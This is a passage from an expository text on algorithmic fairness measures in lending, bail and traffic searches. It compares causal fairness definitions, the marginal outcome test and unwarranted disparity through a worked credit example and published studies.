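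| Change in other borrowers' behaviour | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | −7 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The totals have the same ratio in both groups, so the bank passes. To run this test, an auditor needs the usual marginal outcomes, the rule's error rates in each group, and an estimate of how many people change their behaviour when the cut-off moves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this change in behaviour would be hard to estimate. An experiment that shifted approval rates could measure this response, but only if applicants learned of the new cut-off early enough to act on it.

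The objection depends on whether the decision-maker commits to a rule in advance, as well as on how people respond. An official who decides each case separately takes behaviour as given, because the people involved have already acted. In the model of Lee and colleagues, the ordinary test is then valid even if people anticipated the decision. Knowles and colleagues assumed that police decide searches case by case, although drivers in their model respond to the police. The objection is therefore more serious for a bank that chooses a lending algorithm, or a police chief who issues guidance on whom to stop, than for a judge deciding one defendant's bail.

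## How the causal definitions and the marginal outcome test are linked

Every causal definition of fairness involves an imagined change, either to a person's group or to the decision about that person. Nilforoshan and colleagues sort the definitions into two families by which of the two changes. In the first family, which includes counterfactual fairness and the path-specific definitions, the group changes and the researcher compares decisions. In the second, to which the marginal outcome test belongs, the decision changes and the researcher compares outcomes, for example by asking whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

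### Definitions that vary the decision

Nilforoshan and colleagues give three examples of definitions that vary the decision. In terms of lending, they are:

- Counterfactual equalised odds. Among applicants who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and it does the same among those who would default. In symbols, D is independent of A given Y(1).
- Conditional principal fairness. D is independent of A given Y(0), Y(1) and a chosen set of other characteristics.
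- Counterfactual predictive parity. Among refused applicants, the same share of each group would have repaid, so Y(1) is independent of A given D = 0.

In lending, Y(0) is 0 for everyone because refused applicants have no loan to repay. Principal fairness is therefore the same as counterfactual equalised odds if the set of other characteristics is empty. The two differ in college admissions, where some rejected applicants would graduate elsewhere and others would not.

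The marginal outcome test, which is not on this list, also compares Y(1) between groups, but only for applicants on the borderline. An ordinary outcome test compares it for approved applicants, and counterfactual predictive parity compares it for refused applicants. Under the equal-risk rule, 80 percent of approved applicants in group 0 repay, compared with 72 percent in group 1. Among refused applicants, 60 percent in group 0 and 52 percent in group 1 would have repaid. At the margin, the rate is 70 percent in both groups. Counterfactual predictive parity therefore has the same infra-marginality problem as the ordinary outcome test.

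### Three lending rules and three tests

Each of the three lending rules passes exactly one of the following tests.

| Rule | No direct effect of group, at a given score | Counterfactual fairness | Equal repayment at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | Fails (25 points against group 1) | Fails (40% of decisions would change) | Passes (70% and 70%) |
| Group-blind | Passes | Fails (15% would change) | Fails (75% and 65%) |
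| Counterfactually fair | Fails (15 points in favour of group 1) | Passes | Fails (78% and 62%) |

A little algebra shows why. Let k be the number of points that membership of group 1 takes off a person's score, and let m be the amount by which it lowers the chance of repayment at a given level of thrift. In the example, k is 30 and m is 0.16. One extra point of score or thrift raises the chance of repayment by 0.002. Each test then fixes the difference between group 1's cut-off and group 0's:

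- no direct effect: 0
- counterfactual fairness: −k, or −30
- equal repayment at the margin: m/0.002 − k, or 80 − 30 = 50.

A rule can pass two of the tests only if two of these numbers are equal. If membership lowers scores but not the chance of repayment at a given level of thrift (m = 0), counterfactual fairness and the marginal test require the same cut-offs. If membership doesn't affect scores (k = 0), counterfactual fairness and the direct-effect test require the same cut-offs. The direct-effect and marginal tests agree if m = 0.002k, in which case the score is equally accurate for both groups. All three agree only if membership affects neither scores nor repayment. The bank doesn't control k or m, so it cannot resolve the conflict by changing its cut-offs.

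The tests also differ in what an auditor has to know. An auditor checking counterfactual fairness needs to know k, which cannot be worked out from the bank's records. For the marginal test, it is enough to know that borrowers in group 1 are 10 percentage points less likely to repay than borrowers in group 0 with the same score, since 0.10/0.002 is also 50.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang are more optimistic about reconciling fairness criteria. They define causal versions of equal error rates and calibration, which compare a world where a decision-maker perceives everyone as belonging to group 0 with one where the decision-maker perceives everyone as belonging to group 1. They argue that these versions no longer fundamentally conflict. The usual versions conflict because the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, and comparing the same people in both worlds can remove that difference.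 But this works only if group membership does not change the outcome itself. In the lending example, 70 percent of people would repay if everyone belonged to group 0 and 54 percent if everyone belonged to group 1, so the conflict remains.

### Calibration at the threshold

For an algorithm that approves everyone above a single threshold on some score, the link that Hull draws between the marginal outcome test and calibration can be stated exactly. Define the calibration gap at score s as

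Γ(s) = P(Y(1) = 1 | score = s, A = 0) − P(Y(1) = 1 | score = s, A = 1).

If the threshold is t, every marginal applicant has a score of t, so the gap in marginal outcomes is β = Γ(t).

All three lending rules fit this description, though they use different scores. The equal-risk rule sets a threshold of 70 percent on the predicted chance of repayment, which is calibrated, so the calibration gap is zero. The group-blind rule sets a threshold of 625 on the credit score, where the gap is 10 points. The counterfactually fair rule in effect sets a threshold of 640 on thrift, where the gap is 16 points.

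The auditor can measure this gap from approved applicants just above the threshold, without knowing how refused applicants would have fared. But the result applies only at that threshold. A score could be badly miscalibrated at 550 and the group-blind rule would still pass if the score was calibrated at 625.

*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper from LinkedIn, uses the marginal outcome test as a standard for algorithms. In its toy example, candidates from one group receive a treatment if their qualification is at least 0.4, while candidates from another need 0.8. Comparing the least qualified recipients in each group reveals the double standard, whatever the distribution of qualifications. The paper presents equal marginal outcomes as evidence that equally qualified candidates had equal opportunities. That follows in the toy example because the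 decision depends on true qualification. When a decision-maker can only estimate qualification, marginal outcomes can be equal even if people who would in fact do equally well are treated very unequally.

Redlining is an extreme case. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If both groups repay at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the estimates are calibrated, yet the bank refuses creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier neighbourhoods. The bank passes the marginal outcome test. As *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* points out, it also passes a test for direct effects that adjusts for neighbourhood.

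Suppose that 80 percent of group 0 and 20 percent of group 1 live in neighbourhoods the bank accepts, where on average 75 percent of applicants would repay. In the other neighbourhoods, 65 percent would. The bank then approves 82 percent of the people in group 0 who would repay and 22 percent of those in group 1. Comparing people with the same potential outcome shows the harm that both other tests miss.

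### Unwarranted disparity

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, developed a measure based on this comparison, which Hull calls unwarranted disparity. For a lender, it is

P(Y(1) = 1) × gap among those who would repay + P(Y(1) = 0) × gap among those who would default,

where each gap is group 0's approval rate minus group 1's. Counterfactual equalised odds requires both gaps to be zero. Unwarranted disparity is their average, so it can be zero when they have opposite signs.

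With groups of equal size, 62 percent of all applicants in the lending example would repay.

| Rule | Approved among those who would repay, groups 0 and 1 | Approved among those who would default, groups 0 and 1 | Unwarranted disparity | Marginal gap (group 0 minus group 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 57% and 13% | 33% and 6% | 37.5 points | 0 points |
| Group-blind | 44% and 29% | 22% and 15% | 12.1 points | 10 points |
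| Counterfactually fair | 36% and 38% | 16% and 21% | −3.0 points | 16 points |

The equal-risk rule, which passes the marginal test, has by far the largest unwarranted disparity because it refuses most of the people in group 1 who would repay. Their records do not distinguish them well enough from those who would default. A rule with almost no unwarranted disparity can also fail the marginal test. With cut-offs of 637 for group 0 and 613 for group 1, the disparity would be almost exactly zero, but marginal borrowers would repay 77 percent of the time in group 0 and 63 percent in group 1. Hull observes that equal treatment on average generally requires some bias at the margin.

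The two measures can disagree about which group is treated worse. Under the group-blind rule, applicants in group 1 are less likely to get a loan than equally creditworthy applicants in group 0, yet the marginal test indicates that the bank is stricter with group 0.

To calculate unwarranted disparity, an auditor needs to know what share of all applicants in each group would repay, which is not in the records. The group-blind rule approves 37.5 percent of group 0, and 82.5 percent of those borrowers repay, so borrowers who repay make up 30.9 percent of the group's applicants. If 70 percent of the group's applicants would repay, the bank approves 30.9/70, or 44 percent, of those who would repay.

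Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated the missing number for bail in New York City, where courts assign judges to cases roughly at random. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among the people released would be close to the average for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so they extrapolated from the most lenient ones. Their method depends on this extrapolation, but unlike the earlier study of Miami and Philadelphia, it does not assume that all judges rank defendants in the same way.

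The study used records of about 1.46 million arraignments between 2008 and 2013. The release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Adjusting for criminal history and type of crime as well would have hidden 0.7 points of that remaining gap. A further model attributed the disparity partly to bias at the margin and partly to accurate statistical discrimination, which an outcome test would have missed.

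Potential misconduct may itself reflect discrimination, for instance if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull acknowledge this and limit their claim to discrimination that arises in the bail decision, taking those earlier conditions as given.

### The Texas traffic searches

Traffic searches in Texas show how far the two measures can diverge. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied drivers whom state troopers had stopped for speeding. Troopers were about 160 percent more likely to search Black drivers, and 70 percent more likely to search Hispanic drivers, than white drivers stopped at similar places and times.

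In the study, troopers who searched often found contraband in about the same share of their searches as troopers who seldom searched. If troopers searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who searched more would have found it in a smaller share. Each extra 100 searches turned up contraband about 38 times for white drivers, 38 for Black drivers and 30 for Hispanic drivers. Another method gave 38, 35 and 30, and the difference between white and Black drivers was not statistically significant. The marginal outcome test therefore indicates bias against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers.

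Yet troopers far more often searched Black drivers without finding contraband. Among the drivers they were willing to search, troopers apparently could not tell who was more likely to carry contraband. Feigenberg and Miller estimate that troopers could search every group at the same rate, make as many searches overall and find more contraband. They also find that moving troopers between patrol areas could cut the gap in search rates between Black and white drivers by more than 60 percent without reducing the amount found. These predictions assume that troopers would not change how they search in response to the policy.

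Hull notes that the curves of marginal effects can reveal this disparity, which an auditor who looked only at the margin would miss. A flat curve means the decision-maker is in effect choosing at random within the group. In that case, equal marginal outcomes do not justify searching one group more than another on efficiency grounds.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Unwarranted disparity belongs to a wider class of measures that use different definitions of "equally qualified". Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, define total discrimination as the average difference in treatment between members of different groups who have the same "reference qualification". Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people who look identical to the decision-maker apart from their group. The rest of total discrimination is systemic discrimination, which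 arises because discrimination elsewhere has changed what the decision-maker sees.

The researcher has to choose the reference qualification, and the choice can change the result completely.

| People count as equally qualified if they have the same | Equal-risk | Group-blind | Counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score (using group 1's scores) | 25 | 0 | −15 |
| Repayment outcome if approved | 37.5 | 12.1 | −3.0 |
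| Thrift | 40 | 15 | 0 |

The figures are group 0's average advantage in percentage points. All discrimination is direct when credit score is the reference. With thrift as the reference, systemic discrimination accounts for 15 percentage points under every rule, if the 30 points missing from group 1's scores come from discrimination, such as earlier lenders' refusals. The calculation is the same as in the earlier split into direct and indirect effects.

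*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) is a legal example. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion or transfer, which excluded many Black employees, although having a diploma had little to do with job performance. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in an earlier version of *Systemic Discrimination*, describe this as systemic discrimination without direct discrimination, because Black employees had the same opportunities as white employees with the same education but fewer than white employees who were equally capable.

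Bohren, Hull and Imas measured both kinds in hiring with a method they call an iterated audit. In one experiment, they sent fictitious applications to car businesses. Among applicants without work experience, those with distinctively white names received 13 percentage points more callbacks. Among applicants with experience, the gap was 4 points. But experience raised callbacks by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round made it harder for Black applicants to get that experience. Counting this effect roughly doubled the measured discrimination in the second round. The estimate also required data on how many jobs were available and a survey of how often callbacks led to employment.

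Another experiment used recommendation letters that a language model had written for fictitious men and women with the same résumés. According to the version published in 2025, the experiment concerned science and engineering hiring. Hiring managers offered 21 percent higher wages to applicants with men's names and men's letters than to those with women's names and women's letters. When both had the men's letters, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so a conventional audit that changed only the name would have found little discrimination.

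Telling managers about earlier discrimination may not be enough to correct for it. In an experiment in the earlier version, hiring managers learned that Black applicants had less work experience partly because of past discrimination, but still rated them lower for having less experience.

Whether the marginal outcome test detects systemic discrimination depends on how the earlier discrimination works. If women are as productive as men but get weaker recommendation letters, an employer that takes the letters at face value will reject women who are better than the least productive men it hires, and the test will reveal this. If earlier discrimination makes women less productive by denying them training, an employer that applies one standard of productivity will pass the test.

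The lending example has both effects, and they partly offset each other. If membership of group 1 only lowered scores, marginal borrowers under the group-blind rule would repay 75 percent of the time in group 0 and 81 percent in group 1, and the test would indicate a stricter standard for group 1. But membership also lowers the chance of repayment at a given level of thrift. This reduces the repayment rate of group 1's marginal borrowers to 65 percent, so the test instead indicates a stricter standard for group 0.

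Statistics cannot determine which reference qualification is right, and people's views seem to depend on what they know about the groups. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 85 people rated hypothetical cancer-prediction models. Participants preferred equal accuracy across races when they had no information about differences between the groups. When models trained separately for each race differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a combined model as fairer if it kept that difference. The study covered only one medical scenario and recruited largely from technical and student networks, so it is weak evidence about public opinion on lending or bail.

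### Marginal outcomes in subgroups

The earlier example of older and younger applicants showed that equal marginal outcomes between groups can hide differences within them. A separate test by sex may also miss those differences if they run in opposite directions in the two groups.

Suppose that the two groups have equal numbers of marginal borrowers, half of them women:

| Marginal repayment | Women | Men | Average |
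|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Group 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The bank passes the test by group and by sex, but fails it by sex within each group. This is the marginal version of the classifier that approved only Black men and white women. If marginal outcomes are equal in all four subgroups, they are also equal by group and by sex, but the reverse does not hold.

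The bank can fail the marginal test within group 1 without setting different standards for women and men. Its score may ignore sex and overestimate women's risk, like the online lender's model described earlier. In a similar example from criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women generally pose a lower risk of future violence than men with comparable records, so some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, use separate risk assessment tools for women and men. Separate tools can equalise marginal outcomes, but they give sex a direct effect on the decision. The more subgroups a lender must pass the marginal test for, the more protected attributes its score may have to use.

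The relevant subgroup may also be defined by class rather than race or sex. Feigenberg and Miller (2025), in *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches*, compared searches of the same motorists in different vehicles. Police were more likely to search people driving low-status vehicles. The extra searches prompted by vehicle status were less likely to yield contraband when the motorist had a low income. Feigenberg and Miller suggest that arresting poorer people causes officers less trouble, which would be a reason to search them on weaker evidence.

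The link between marginal outcomes and calibration extends to any number of subgroups. If a score is calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection, which computer scientists call multicalibration, then any single threshold on that score passes the marginal test in all of them. Passing the test at one threshold is a much weaker condition, since it shows only that people who score at that threshold are equally likely to repay in each subgroup.

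Even that weaker result takes a lot of data. To estimate a repayment rate of 70 percent to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 320 marginal borrowers in each subgroup. If 5 percent of applicants score just above the cut-off, the auditor needs about 6,500 applicants per subgroup. Covering all 1,024 combinations of ten two-valued attributes would take more than 6 million applicants.

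### The cost of requiring fairness

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to causal fairness definitions on the grounds of their consequences. They consider decision-makers who all value good outcomes but differ in how much they also value diversity. In their college example, the value of admitting a student with characteristics x is

u(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ × 1(A = 1),

where group 1 is under-represented and λ, which is at least zero, is the weight on diversity. If λ is 0.25, the college values a student from group 1 as much as another student whose chance of graduating is 25 percentage points higher. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the same budget is better for every such decision-maker, whatever their λ.

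The following table applies this to the lending example, with 1,000 applicants in each group and 600 loans.

| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans to group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 472 | 100 |
| Group-blind | 466 | 225 |
| Counterfactually fair (cut-offs of 640 and 610) | 456 | 300 |
| Cut-offs of 642 and 608 | 454 | 310 |
| Lottery | 372 | 300 |

Among the first four rules, those that result in more repaid loans give fewer loans to group 1, so the best rule depends on λ. The lottery is strongly dominated because the cut-offs of 642 and 608 result in both more repaid loans and more loans to group 1.

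Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual equalised odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) are strongly dominated for almost every distribution of characteristics and potential outcomes. The exceptions are as rare as a randomly chosen number being exactly one half. The theorem requires that value vary continuously, without large clusters of equally valuable applicants. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and policies that satisfy it can avoid being strongly dominated, though not in some common cases.

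Counterfactual equalised odds illustrates why the theorem holds. An undominated rule has one cut-off per group. If the bank makes 600 loans and must approve equal shares of the applicants who would repay, its cut-offs have to be about 638 and 612. It would then approve 17 percent of would-be defaulters in group 0 and 20 percent in group 1, but the definition requires these shares to be equal too. Both requirements could hold only by coincidence, and a tiny change in the distribution would break the equality. The same argument applies to ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

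However, a bank's best available policy passes the marginal outcome test only if the bank places no weight on diversity. A bank with weight λ on diversity sets a minimum chance of repayment for group 1 that is λ lower than for group 0, so its marginal gap equals λ. The equal-risk rule is best if λ is zero, the group-blind rule if it is 0.10, and the counterfactually fair rule if it is 0.16.

### When fair rules become lotteries

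Another theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues applies to counterfactual fairness and to path-specific definitions that compare people with the same full record. In their admissions example, the college sees only race and a test score, and a student with any score might have had any other score if they had been of another race. The only policy that then satisfies the definition is to admit everyone with the same probability.

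The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission, say 40 percent. If they had belonged to the other group, their average chance would also have to be 40 percent. But they might have had any score in that group, and nobody's chance exceeds 40 percent. Every member of the other group must therefore have a chance of exactly 40 percent. This means everyone in the first group would have had a 40 percent chance in the other group, so they must have the same chance in their own.

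If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, then age would be the only information it could use. A rule may depend on characteristics that the protected attribute does not affect, but not on a test score that the attribute affects in unpredictable ways.

The lending example avoids this outcome because membership of group 1 lowers everyone's score by exactly 30 points. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception. If the effect on the score is constant, a rule can satisfy the definition by setting the groups' cut-offs that far apart, as the counterfactually fair rule does. That rule is also undominated, since a bank with λ = 0.16 would choose it.

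The exception can fail if the effect of group membership varies from person to person. Suppose that being in group 1 lowered people's scores by 20 to 40 points, and the bank could not tell by how much for each person. A score of 610 in group 1 would then correspond to scores from 630 to 650 in group 0, which would correspond to scores from 590 to 630 in group 1, and so on. These links would eventually connect every applicant, so by the argument above the bank would have to hold a lottery. In the table, that would reduce the number of repaid loans from 456 to 372 without increasing the number of loans to group 1.

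Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant effects unlikely in practice, which seems right for test scores and credit scores. They propose instead choosing policies directly for their expected consequences, including any value placed on diversity. This also requires causal knowledge and agreement on what to value. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour treating people with similar risk alike, but accept that lending standards that differ by group could sometimes be justified, for example to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

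### Audit standards and design rules

These theorems describe what happens when a designer must satisfy a definition exactly. An auditor can use the same definition to find out how a process affects people without requiring a perfect result. Under the group-blind rule, for instance, 15 percent of decisions would change if the applicant's group changed, because group 1's scores are missing 30 points. The best response might be to help people build credit records and leave the bank's cut-offs as they are. The effect still deserves attention even though a lottery would also remove it.

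This reply is convincing if failing the audit leads to further investigation, as failing the four-fifths rule is supposed to. It is weaker if failure brings an automatic penalty, because lenders would then design their rules to pass, and requiring exact counterfactual fairness could push them towards the lotteries that Nilforoshan and colleagues warn about. A regulator could reduce that pressure by tolerating some effect of group membership, but would have to decide how much and through which characteristics.
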